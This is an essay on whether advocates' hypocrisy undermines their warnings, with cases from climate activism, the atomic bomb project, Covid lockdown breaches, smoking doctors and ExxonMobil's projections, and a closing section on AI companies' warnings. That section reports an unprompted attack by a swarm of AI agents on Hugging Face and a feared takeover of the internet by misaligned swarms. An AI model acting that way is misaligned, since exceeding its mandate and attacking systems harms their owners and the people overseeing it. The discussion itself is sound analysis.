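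The divestment movement asks universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Its organisers hope to make the companies so disreputable that politicians will stop taking their money. Schneider, Schwarze and colleagues (2016), in *The Hypocrite's Trap*, describe how the American coal industry and its allies in oil, gas, think tanks and the media responded. The response has three steps, which a 2023 review by the linguist Violeta Stojičić sets out clearly:

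1. **Establishing ignorance.** The industry portrays activists as naive about how the world works, so that knowledge of markets appears to be the only knowledge that matters.
2. **Exposing complicity.** It points out that the activists use fossil fuels themselves, and so help to keep the industry going.
3. **Naming hypocrisy.** It shames them as hypocrites and claims the moral high ground for itself, for instance as the supplier of energy to the world's poor.

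In February 2015, just before a day of divestment protests, the Environmental Policy Alliance released a cartoon about breaking up with fossil fuels, with Bill McKibben as one of the characters. According to Grist's *Big Oil is desperate for your love*, the cartoon warned viewers that the break-up would leave them in a cold, dark cave without clothes or gadgets. McKibben's organisation 350.org replied the next day with *Breaking Up With Fossil Fuels is Easy to Do* (2015), which called the Alliance a front for the oil industry.

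The second step is usually correct. Grist conceded that the cartoon had a point, since nearly everything people do and own relies on fossil fuels. But this doesn't make the activists inconsistent. They ask institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies, so a student would break that rule by keeping coal shares of her own, but not by heating her flat with gas. A tenant can likewise campaign for rent control while paying rent to her landlord. The charge of hypocrisy works only if the audience mistakes a demand about investing for one about shopping. Schwarze, Peeples and colleagues (2017) argue similarly in *Inside the Coal Industry's Rhetorical Playbook* that people can criticise conditions from which they also benefit.

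A better objection to divestment is that if people go on buying coal, a university that sells its shares only passes them to another owner, and the mine stays open. Activists' own energy use has no bearing on this objection. One answer is that divestment works by damaging the companies' reputation. The Justice's *Bill McKibben urges fossil fuel divestment in talk* (2016) reports that McKibben thought the companies were not yet stigmatised enough, because politicians, particularly Republicans in Congress, still took their money.

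A questioner at that talk asked McKibben about the charge of hypocrisy, and whether it was also hypocritical for someone to cut their own carbon use but not divest. He recommended doing both, and then demanded the same consistency from colleges that boast of greener cafeterias. "It makes no sense to have a filthy endowment and an otherwise clean campus," he said. This demand is fairer, because a college that says it wants to reduce fossil fuel use controls both its kitchens and its investments.

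Critics can use the trap without denying the danger. *Under Pressure*, the book by Schneider, Schwarze and colleagues that contains the chapter on the trap, opens with an article by Brian Ricketts, the head of Europe's coal trade association. Ricketts mocked green campaigners who wore smart suits and carried smartphones, "the products of fossil fuels", while they told his industry to stop producing. Yet he accepted that people would have to adapt to a warming climate. Beck calls this a shift from theoretical denial, which rejects the science, to practical denial, which holds that societies cannot or need not cut emissions yet.

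Schneider and colleagues say they largely sympathise with the environmental movement, and "trap" is a loaded word for an argument. They studied what the industry published, not how audiences reacted to it, so their work shows how the argument is put together, but their claim that it silences critics needs other evidence.

### Can hunting for hypocrites lower public standards?

According to Behavioral Scientist's *Our Hypocrisy Blind Spot*, the political theorist David Runciman thinks politicians make the charge so often because it is the way to do "the maximum possible damage to your political opponent in thirty seconds of airtime". He also thinks that the hunt for hypocrites can itself be hypocritical. Bennet Francis, writing for the University of Reading, takes Runciman's term "second-order hypocrisy" to mean hypocrisy about how hypocritical people necessarily are. A review of Runciman's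 book in Prospect defines it as hypocrisy that people do not admit even to themselves. Both definitions fit an accuser who falsely claims, perhaps believing it himself, that he lives up to everything he says in public.

Francis explains how this can weaken public standards. If people come to think that only saints may defend a rule, ordinary people will stop defending it for fear of being exposed next. The rule then loses most of its supporters, although nobody has argued against it.

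O'Brien and Whelan (2023), in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, make the stronger claim that even if political hypocrisy is bad, calling it out is worse. Their main reason is that the accusation disqualifies a speaker without addressing what the speaker said. They add that the easiest way to avoid the charge is to keep quiet or promise less. Many democracies profess respect for human rights but don't act accordingly. If they stopped professing it, they would be consistent, but critics would lose a standard to hold them to, and their conduct would probably get worse.

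In 2017, Bill McKibben attacked Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, for promising climate action while his country went on extracting oil. Donald Trump, he wrote, was "at least" not a stunning hypocrite about the climate. McKibben plainly did not want Trudeau to become more like Trump, but a voter who ranked the two leaders by consistency alone would have to prefer Trump, because he had promised no climate action.

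On the other side, Isserow and Klein think the threat of being called a hypocrite is good for moral debate, partly because it makes people slower to condemn others. Francis also thinks it is fair to demand consistency from governments, but not from campaigners such as Emma Thompson.

Francis's distinction is sound, but it does not fully answer O'Brien and Whelan, who also worry about accusations against politicians. Critics can avoid most of the damage O'Brien and Whelan describe by naming the broken commitment without judging the politician's character. Telling a minister "This mine is incompatible with your promise to phase out coal" gives him a specific criticism to answer and a way to put it right. If he is only called a hypocrite, he can resolve the charge just as well by dropping the promise. It therefore helps to ask what would satisfy the accuser. Greenpeace would have been content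 if the government had cancelled the runway, but nothing suggests that Bolt would have supported climate policy if Gore had moved to a smaller home.

### Researchers who fly

Climate researchers are an awkward case because they know the evidence better than almost anyone. Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 university researchers around the world for *Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (2020). Climate researchers took about five flights a year, compared with about four for those in other fields. Professors flew the most. Climate researchers were also more likely to have offset their flights or tried to reduce them.

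Climate researchers' flying mostly shows that flying is a poor guide to belief, though it can look damning. If people flew because they doubted the danger, those who had studied it most closely should fly least, unless they secretly disbelieved their own results. It is more plausible that they fly for fieldwork, international projects and conferences. It is still fair to ask whether they need all those flights.

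Boykoff and Oonk (2018), in *Evaluating the perils and promises of academic climate advocacy*, asked 247 American researchers and graduate students how they would respond to a colleague's carbon footprint. About two thirds were natural scientists and the rest social scientists. Respondents tended to agree that advocacy from someone with a small footprint would compel them to change. Social scientists agreed more strongly than natural scientists, by about half a point on a scale from -3 to 3. Younger people agreed more strongly than older ones, with an estimated difference of about one point between someone in their twenties and someone in their sixties.

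Boykoff and Oonk's survey found that a large carbon footprint did not reduce a researcher's credibility, except among respondents who called themselves liberal. About 80 percent of respondents were liberal, however, so the exception covers most of the sample. Boykoff and Oonk contrast their result with experiments by Attari and colleagues, in which a large footprint sharply reduced a researcher's credibility. But they recruited volunteers through academic societies and asked them to predict their own reactions, which is weaker evidence than comparing the reactions of people who have read different descriptions. Academics who fly a lot may also be reluctant to say that flying discredits a colleague.

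The case for giving up flights rests partly on this evidence about audiences. A researcher who flies less removes an easy excuse for ignoring her and may persuade younger colleagues in particular. Flying less may also harm her career less than she fears. In *Academic air travel has a limited influence on professional success*, Wynes, Donner and colleagues (2019) studied academics at the University of British Columbia. After allowing for discipline and career length, they found no relationship between academics' flight emissions and how often others cited their work. Those who flew more did earn more, but this may be partly because successful academics receive more invitations to travel.

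Critics of the idea that climate researchers should avoid flying reply that one researcher's flights make almost no difference to the climate, and that giving them up can harm the researcher's work or career. People who study glaciers have to travel to them. A doctoral student in New Zealand who never flies may not meet most of the people who could hire her, while a famous professor in London can turn down invitations and still be heard. A public pledge not to fly also carries a political risk, because it supports the idea that climate action consists mainly of personal sacrifice. And it may not satisfy people who are looking for a fault, since they can move on to the researcher's diet or house.

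These arguments are strongest against giving up flying entirely, and few of them justify flying to a two-day meeting that would work as well by video. Flying less may also be enough to satisfy an audience, since researchers who partly reformed regained credibility in the experiments by Attari and colleagues. Many of the disadvantages also come from giving up flights while others keep flying. If a conference offers good remote sessions, or a university pays for trains and stops counting foreign talks towards promotion, a junior researcher can fly less without falling behind her rivals. Researchers who want governments to change the rules for everyone have some reason to start with the rules of their own profession.

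### Emergencies, net zero and the emissions gap

Governments and large companies have fewer excuses than individual advocates, because their decisions affect a lot of emissions and they can plan years ahead. On 17 June 2019 Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency. The next day Trudeau's government approved an expansion of the Trans Mountain pipeline, which carries oil from Alberta to the Pacific coast. Trudeau said the revenue would help pay for clean energy. That is a leverage argument, like the one for Gore's flights, and it needs the same proof that the good outweighs the harm.

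Companies more often face criticism for promises that fall due a long time from now. A net-zero pledge is a promise to add no more greenhouse gas to the air than the organisation removes or pays others to remove. In 2020 BP promised net zero by 2050 and a 40 percent cut in its oil and gas output by 2030. It weakened the output target to 25 percent in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025, when it also announced more spending on oil and gas. Nobody can show that BP has missed its 2050 target until that year, and most of the executives who set it will have retired by then. A company can therefore make a distant pledge at little risk, and observers can learn much more from its nearer targets.

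How quickly emissions fall before a distant target date also matters, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air. Two companies might each emit 10 million tonnes a year in 2026 and promise to reach zero in 2050. If one cuts its emissions in a straight line, it will emit 120 million tonnes in total. If the other changes nothing until 2045 and then cuts steadily to zero by 2050, it will also keep its promise but emit 215 million tonnes, almost 80 percent more. Greta Thunberg's complaint about distant targets is therefore reasonable even when the people who set them are sincere.

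The United Nations Environment Programme compares all governments' climate promises with their policies every year. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected that the policies then in place, which fell short of governments' national pledges, would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. Fully carrying out the pledges would lower the projection to 2.3 to 2.5°C, still above the goal governments agreed to in the 2015 Paris Agreement, which was to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C.

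Neither gap gives a reason to doubt that emissions warm the planet. The projections for policies and for pledges use the same physics and differ in how much greenhouse gas they assume people will emit. If governments break their pledges, projected warming rises, so a critic who concludes from broken pledges that the danger is small has it nearly backwards. The gaps do show that cutting emissions is expensive or unpopular enough for governments to put it off. A new grid has to be paid for before the next election, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries or people not yet old enough to vote.

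The measurements of climate change and most of the expert advice to governments are public, so there is little need to infer what the advisers really think from a government's inaction. Governments also do both more and less than their beliefs would suggest. In 2007 Paul Kelly, a columnist for *The Australian*, wrote that Prime Minister John Howard had adopted a climate policy with his head and not his heart, and still did not accept what Kelly called the "apocalyptic science". Anyone who judged the danger by government decisions would have thought it grew when Howard changed his policy and shrank when Trudeau approved his pipeline, though neither decision was based on a new discovery about the climate.

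## What do nuclear weapons, epidemics and other hazards show?

The worst effects that climate campaigners warn of are still decades away, so nobody can check their conduct against the outcome. That comparison is possible for some older hazards. Cigarettes and Covid-19 killed a great many people, the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb, and the planet warmed about as fast as an oil company's scientists had projected. Before these outcomes were known, a listener could have tried to judge each danger by watching how the people who knew most about it behaved. This would have worked in some of these cases but badly misled the listener in others.

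### The scientists who built the bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, helped to start the American atomic bomb project and later tried to stop the United States from using the bomb. According to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might make such a weapon possible, and in 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. In December 1942 he saw the first sustained chain reaction, in Chicago, and told the physicist Enrico Fermi that it would go down as a "black day in the history of mankind". He continued to work for the project until the war ended.

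In January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush, who had directed the early uranium research, to speed up work on the bomb. He argued that the public would not understand atomic weapons, or make the sacrifices peace required, unless someone used them in the current war. By the summer of 1945 he was trying to prevent their use.

Much of Szilard's conduct makes sense given what he thought Germany was doing. He later recalled that he and his colleagues had feared a German bomb and believed that only bombs of their own could deter it. Someone who builds a weapon only because a rival might build it first should reconsider when that threat ends. Szilard began asking what the work was for in the spring of 1945, when Germany was close to defeat.

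Szilard wrote a memorandum warning of an arms race with the Soviet Union, but Roosevelt died before he could deliver it. President Truman's office sent him to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state. When Szilard said that the Soviet Union might soon have a bomb, Byrnes replied that General Leslie Groves, who led the project, had told him there was no uranium in Russia. Byrnes also thought that Congress would want results from the two billion dollars spent, and that the bomb might make the Soviets easier to manage. He did not ask Szilard why he had helped to build a bomb he feared.

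In *The Franck Report*, finished on 11 June 1945, a committee of seven Chicago scientists, including Szilard, acknowledged that it might seem strange for the scientists who had started the project to be reluctant to use the bomb (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They answered that they had hurried only because they feared Germany would build a bomb and use it without scruple. An army censor inked out the next sentence of the report. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations.

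They based their case on a forecast that anyone with the right training could examine. The basic physics was common knowledge, and a country as large as the Soviet Union was unlikely to lack uranium, so they expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to catch up fully.

According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee's chairman, James Franck, took the report to Washington, where an aide to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told him falsely that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticising the committee for ignoring the lives that the bomb might save. He added that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have "no adequate warning" of what the next war would bring. Szilard had made a similar argument in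 January 1944.

Compton also sat on a panel with Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer that advised the government on the bomb's use. The *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the work before using the weapon, but the panel saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. All these men had helped to build the bomb, so an official could not use their conduct to decide which of them to believe.

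The Franck committee was right about the arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) called the committee's report a "prescient warning". Soviet spies inside the American project, whom the committee did not discuss, probably helped the Soviet Union build the bomb sooner. The committee also saw no other way to protect the United States from sudden attack without an international agreement than to disperse its industry and city dwellers. The United States did not do this, and nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons. That doesn't prove that the danger was small, since a country can survive a serious risk by luck.

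After Hiroshima, Szilard persuaded the University of Chicago to hold a meeting about the bomb's consequences. One guest, Joseph Weiner, a wartime official in charge of civilian supplies, predicted that there would be neither a preventive war nor an agreement with inspections. He expected the Soviet Union to get the bomb eventually and a new equilibrium to follow. Szilard later admitted that Weiner had shown more foresight than the rest of them.

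### What dissent cost, and who heard it

Early in July 1945 Szilard drafted a petition to Truman that opposed using the bomb on moral grounds. Fifty-nine scientists signed the first version. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), a milder version dated 17 July, carried his name and 69 others. Szilard found that the chemists in the laboratory would not sign, because they thought the only issue was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it.

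Franck and several others would sign Szilard's petition only if it went through official channels. Szilard suspected that officials would delay it until the war was over, but gave in. Groves received it on 25 July and kept it for a week. Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

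Groves did attack Szilard personally, though for disloyalty rather than hypocrisy. In October 1942 he drafted a letter calling Szilard an "enemy alien" and proposing to intern him for the rest of the war. Compton talked him out of sending it, but Groves kept Szilard under surveillance. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows him asking Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, what Szilard had said at a meeting two years before. Cherwell replied that Szilard had been discreet "to the point of brusqueness", but had always been fixated on the international implications, and that he had not taken the conversation very seriously. After the war Szilard failed to get a post at the new Argonne National Laboratory, largely because of Groves's influence, according to the Department of Energy.

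Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, acted on the same fear of Germany more consistently. In *Rotblat Account*, he says that Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then fighting on the Allied side. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their own project, Rotblat asked to go home. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds for this reason.

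Security officers responded with a thick dossier in which they accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could easily refute the dates in it, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless. But the chief forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. On the way, a box with all his research notes and letters disappeared from a train, and nobody ever found it.

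Rotblat's departure is good evidence that he had meant what he said about Germany, since a man who merely liked the work would have stayed. But it could not serve as a warning at the time, because almost nobody knew why he had left. Szilard stayed, kept his access to the laboratory and could at least circulate a petition, though neither man changed the decision to use the bomb.

Rotblat asked his former colleagues why they hadn't left too. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right before debating what to do with the bomb. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists left questions about the bomb's use to others. None of these reasons depends on thinking the bomb harmless, so it would have been a serious mistake to conclude that there was little to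 fear because the scientists stayed. Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee that he himself would act differently if the same situation arose again.

### Breaking lockdown

In March 2020 the British government ordered people to stay at home to slow the spread of Covid-19. On 22 May two newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior aide, had driven 420 kilometres to a family estate with his son and his wife, who was thought to have Covid-19. Three days later Cummings, who kept his job, said he had feared that he and his wife would both become too ill to look after their son.

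If that explanation was true, the journey was evidence that he took the disease seriously, because a man who thought the virus harmless would not have needed emergency childcare. His later trip to Barnard Castle, which he said was to test whether he could see well enough to drive back to London, is harder to explain. But even a completely selfish breach would have shown only that he put his family's convenience above the rule. Covid-19 went on to appear on more than 200,000 death certificates in the United Kingdom.

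Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, is a closer example of a scientist who ignores his own advice. His team's projections had helped persuade the government to impose the lockdown. He resigned as an adviser early that May, after a newspaper reported that a woman had visited him at home. He said he had believed he was immune because he had recently had the virus. The visit had no bearing on the projections, which other epidemiologists could check.

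The Cummings affair reduced public confidence in the government. *The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020), a letter in *The Lancet*, analysed 220,755 survey responses given by 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales between 24 April and 11 June 2020. Participants rated their confidence in their government's handling of the pandemic from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). People in England rated the central government, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their devolved governments. The researchers weighted the sample to match the population on basic characteristics.

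Confidence in the government started to fall in England on 22 May. It fell fastest around 25 May, when Cummings made his televised statement and online searches for his name peaked, and it had not recovered by mid-June. Scotland and Wales showed no similar drop. In the same surveys, people did not lose confidence in the health service or in their access to food and medicine. General gloom or weariness with the pandemic is therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

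The letter provides much less evidence on whether people stopped following the rules. Adherence was already declining before 22 May, and the difference between England's decline and that of the other two nations grew over the next three weeks. But the government had announced on 10 May that England would begin to reopen, while Scotland and Wales kept their restrictions and their message. People in England might have relaxed because of that announcement, Cummings, or both, and a comparison between nations cannot separate the two. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in response to the letter added that trust had already been lower in England, so the affair may have been "a 'last straw' rather than a decisive moment".

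Fancourt and colleagues drew on earlier research linking trust in government to people's willingness to follow rules, but other studies found a less consistent link. *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic*, which uses British data that follow the same people over time, notes that early surveys associated compliance with trust, but in some cases with mistrust. Mistrust could encourage compliance because someone who thinks the government is careless has a reason to protect herself. In the first study of *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19*, political trust had no overall relationship with how much distancing people reported. It mattered only in combination with trust in other people. Those who trusted others reported less distancing if they also distrusted the government. That study was not about Cummings and could not establish causes,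 but it is a reason not to treat a fall in confidence as a fall in compliance.

The survey question in *The Lancet* was also about the competence of the government Cummings worked for, not about the virus. People who rated the government lower may have been just as afraid of Covid-19 as before, and angrier because of that fear.

### Doctors who smoked

From 1946 the American tobacco company R. J. Reynolds advertised that more doctors smoked Camels than any other cigarette, inviting smokers to treat doctors' habits as medical evidence. The doctors' smoking was reasonably good evidence of what they believed. Few of them in 1946 thought that cigarettes would kill them, and an individual can avoid a cigarette's harm by not smoking it, so the excuses that climate advocates have for flying do not apply. But the doctors did not know how dangerous smoking was either, as the first large studies linking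 it to lung cancer came out in 1950.

The epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who ran the British study, then made much better use of doctors' smoking as evidence. In 1951 they wrote to the country's doctors to ask about their smoking habits. About 40,000 replied, and the researchers and their successors recorded their deaths and the causes for half a century. Among men born between 1900 and 1930, those who went on smoking cigarettes died about ten years younger on average than those who had never smoked. The records of doctors' deaths allowed researchers to measure a danger that a patient in 1951 could not have learned about by copying his doctor's habits.

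As the evidence accumulated, British doctors gave up smoking faster than the public did. Doll himself stopped while working on the first study. In the 1950s, seeing doctors quit would have been a good clue that smoking was dangerous, because they were responding to evidence that most of their patients had not yet absorbed. Doctors who kept smoking were a poorer clue to the risk, since nicotine is addictive and many of them presumably wanted to stop.

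Doctors who smoke also give the warning less often. In a study published in 2009, Andrew Pipe and colleagues surveyed 2,836 general practitioners in 16 countries, 42 percent of whom smoked. Of the smokers, 64 percent volunteered that smoking was harmful, compared with 77 percent of the non-smokers. The smokers were also less likely to discuss smoking with patients at every visit (34 percent compared with 45 percent).

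These are self-reports from doctors who happened to be available, and they do not show the direction of cause and effect. Smoking may make a doctor reluctant to raise the subject, or doctors who take the danger less seriously may be more likely to smoke. Still, 82 percent of the doctors who smoked, compared with 88 percent of non-smokers, agreed that quitting was the single biggest step a smoker could take for their health. Patients of the doctors who smoked were therefore at more risk of hearing nothing about smoking than of getting bad advice.

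### What Exxon's scientists projected

The oil company ExxonMobil had the opposite mismatch, because its scientists treated the danger as real while its executives told the public that it was doubtful. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications for global temperature projections reported by scientists at Exxon or, after its 1999 merger with Mobil, at ExxonMobil. They found 16 projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from other researchers.

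Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming that followed and counted it as accurate if the difference fell within the statistical uncertainty. By this test, 10 of the 16 projections matched the observed rise in temperature over time. The share rises to 10 of 12 if each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains. On a second measure, which accounts for emissions not following the scenarios exactly, 12 of the 16 matched. The paper therefore gives its result as a range, from 63 to 83 percent.

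A projection with wide error bars passes such a test more easily than one with none, so the researchers also calculated a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero.

| | ExxonMobil's projections | Academic and government models |
|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20°C (± 0.04) | 0.19°C (± 0.03) |
| Average skill score | 67 percent | 69 percent |

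The models that the company's scientists ran themselves scored slightly higher, at 72 to 75 percent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, which did much to make global warming a public issue, scored between 38 and 66 percent on the measure of temperature over time. ExxonMobil's scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around the year 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect.

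Exxon's executives told the public something else. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. In 1982 the company's staff had circulated a projection to managers that put the difference in warming at 1.3°C.

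When the study came out, a company spokesman said that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. ExxonMobil has also long argued that it did not hide its research, since its scientists published it. This is partly true. Five of the 12 documents were publications, including one from 1985 that contained the projection with the highest skill score, 99 percent. But publishing a result in a technical volume does not make it honest to tell newspaper readers and television viewers that no such result is possible. In 2019 the company won a fraud case in New York, but that case concerned what it had told investors about the cost of future climate rules, not its statements about the science.

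The researchers are not neutral. The paper discloses that Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported the divestment movement. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work, according to the University of Miami's record of the paper by Supran and colleagues. These ties are a reason to check which documents and methods the researchers chose, but they do not change the temperature record or the graphs in Exxon's files, which are public.

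It is harder to establish whether Raymond was insincere. People in a company can disagree, and he may have persuaded himself that his scientists were wrong. The memos prove that managers received the projections, but not that every executive accepted them. Spending is better evidence of what people in a company believe, because building for a higher sea costs money that is wasted unless the sea rises. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in 2015 that Mobil engineers had allowed for half a metre of sea-level rise when they designed a gas project off Nova Scotia in the 1990s.

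### Comparing the hazards

| What insiders did | Tempting inference | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists kept building the bomb after Germany dropped out | It was not very dangerous | No |
| Cummings broke lockdown | The virus was not serious | No |
| Doctors smoked in the 1940s | Cigarettes were safe | No |
| British doctors gave up smoking in the 1950s | Cigarettes were dangerous | Yes |
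| Exxon's scientists projected warming, and Mobil's engineers built for it | Warming was real | Yes |

People's conduct was a poor guide to the danger for two reasons. The doctors of the 1940s acted on their beliefs, but those beliefs were uninformed. The bomb scientists were as well informed as anyone, but curiosity, patriotism and ambition influenced where they worked more than fear did. Conduct was a good guide when people had studied the evidence and had no strong reason to act as they did unless the danger was real. An oil company does not gain by forecasting harm from oil, so its scientists' projections deserved more weight than the same figures from a solar firm would have.

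In the table, both correct inferences concluded that something was dangerous because people took precautions, and all three mistaken ones concluded that something was safe because people took none. This fits the earlier point that a burdensome precaution is strong evidence of belief, while its absence is only weak evidence of disbelief. But five examples are too few to establish a rule, and these were not randomly selected.

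All of these dangers turned out to be real. Historians who collect only warnings that came true will find many inconsistent people who were right and none who were wrong. Suppose half of all people who warn of disasters ignore their own advice, and the share is the same for real and false alarms. Their conduct would then be no evidence of whether a warning is true, yet a book of famous catastrophes would still include many hypocrites who were right. Someone who trusted every warning, however foolish, would also be right about every case on this list, so the count has to include forecasts that failed.

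Publicity distorts the sample further. Cummings made the front pages because he was powerful and did not resign, while thousands of officials who stayed at home were not news. Supran and colleagues chose ExxonMobil partly because more of its projections are public than any other company's, and those memos came to light because reporters looked for them. Nobody has had much reason to search the files of any firm whose scientists privately forecast a disaster that never came. A fair test would list warnings before anyone knew the outcome, record how each person who gave one behaved at the time, and wait to see which warnings came true.

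## Are the warnings of AI companies believable when they build what they warn about?

Szilard and Rotblat worried about the bomb while working on a secret government project in which neither owned shares. The people who run the leading AI companies warn about AI in public while they sell it. Like the bomb scientists, they know the technology first-hand, so their opinion is worth having.

In 2023, the heads of the major AI companies and hundreds of researchers, investors and academics signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Lennard, 2026, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*). The statement gave no probability, date or remedy and set no requirements for the signers' own companies, so an executive who signed it and went back to building AI broke no promise.

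Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was much more definite in September 2026, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

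He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier AI company with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and governments to seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop training new models. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about the pace and also promised to admit evaluators, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

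### What else the warnings might be for

One suspicion is that the warnings advertise the product. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that investors who pay record prices need to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end humanity. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He does not accuse anyone of lying and grants that the risks can be real, but he thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

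A sales benefit would weaken the warnings as evidence but not make them worthless. In the earlier example, a warning from a speaker known to be sincere raised belief in the danger from 10 to about 31 percent. If a sales benefit raised the chance of a warning from 80 to 90 percent when the danger is real, and from 20 to 50 percent when it is not, the same warning would raise belief only to about 17 percent.

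It is unclear how well the warnings sell anything. Businesses want a capable, obedient assistant, but Amodei warns that AI companies may lose control of their systems. Advertising explains boasts about power better than it explains his admission that Anthropic had had incidents like the one at Hugging Face, though less severe. Stock prices are also inconclusive. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on 30 November, when news of a second essay by Amodei came out, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to the company, acknowledges that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

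Lennard's own charge, in The Intercept, is that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already does and is a convenient way to avoid them, whatever the executives believe. She finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. If the charge is right, people who hear about extinction should worry less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, and found that headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. The growing opposition that Lennard describes also followed more than three years of warnings about extinction, so if the warnings were meant to distract, they did not work very well.

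A company can neglect present harms even if the public does not. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at a research group critical of the industry, says that Anthropic has concentrated on distant catastrophes since its first safety policy and paid too little attention to ordinary chatbot errors. This criticism of the company's priorities could be correct even if the distant catastrophes are real.

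The remaining suspicion is that the companies want rules that would shut out their rivals. It mostly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed a letter in July 2026 supporting a permissive policy towards these models, but Anthropic refused. Amodei says he does not want to ban them as a category, but he does want mandatory safety tests. Tech Trenches observes that a company which has just raised $81 billion can pay for such tests more easily than a newcomer can.

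Anthropic has an interest here, since open-weight models compete with its own. But most of the major companies signed the letter in favour of open models, which is evidence against an industry-wide plot to get those models banned by warning of extinction.

Anthropic's draft bill also fits the charge poorly. According to Tech Trenches, which cites Politico, the company had been showing congressional offices a text under which only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model. It would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. Making models so hard to block would have protected Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic.

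Anthropic's draft bill is a better reason to doubt how much regulation the company wants for itself. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some ideas because they were too new to put into legal language, and promised to revise the part about state law. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running blog on AI, found this reply inadequate in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought it a bad sign that Anthropic would offer such a text as a starting point as late as September, when Amodei had called for the industry to slow down.

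### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all of these suspicions clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

He supports the first point with a 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which covered 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences. He says most of them were academics. More than half of those surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have more priority.

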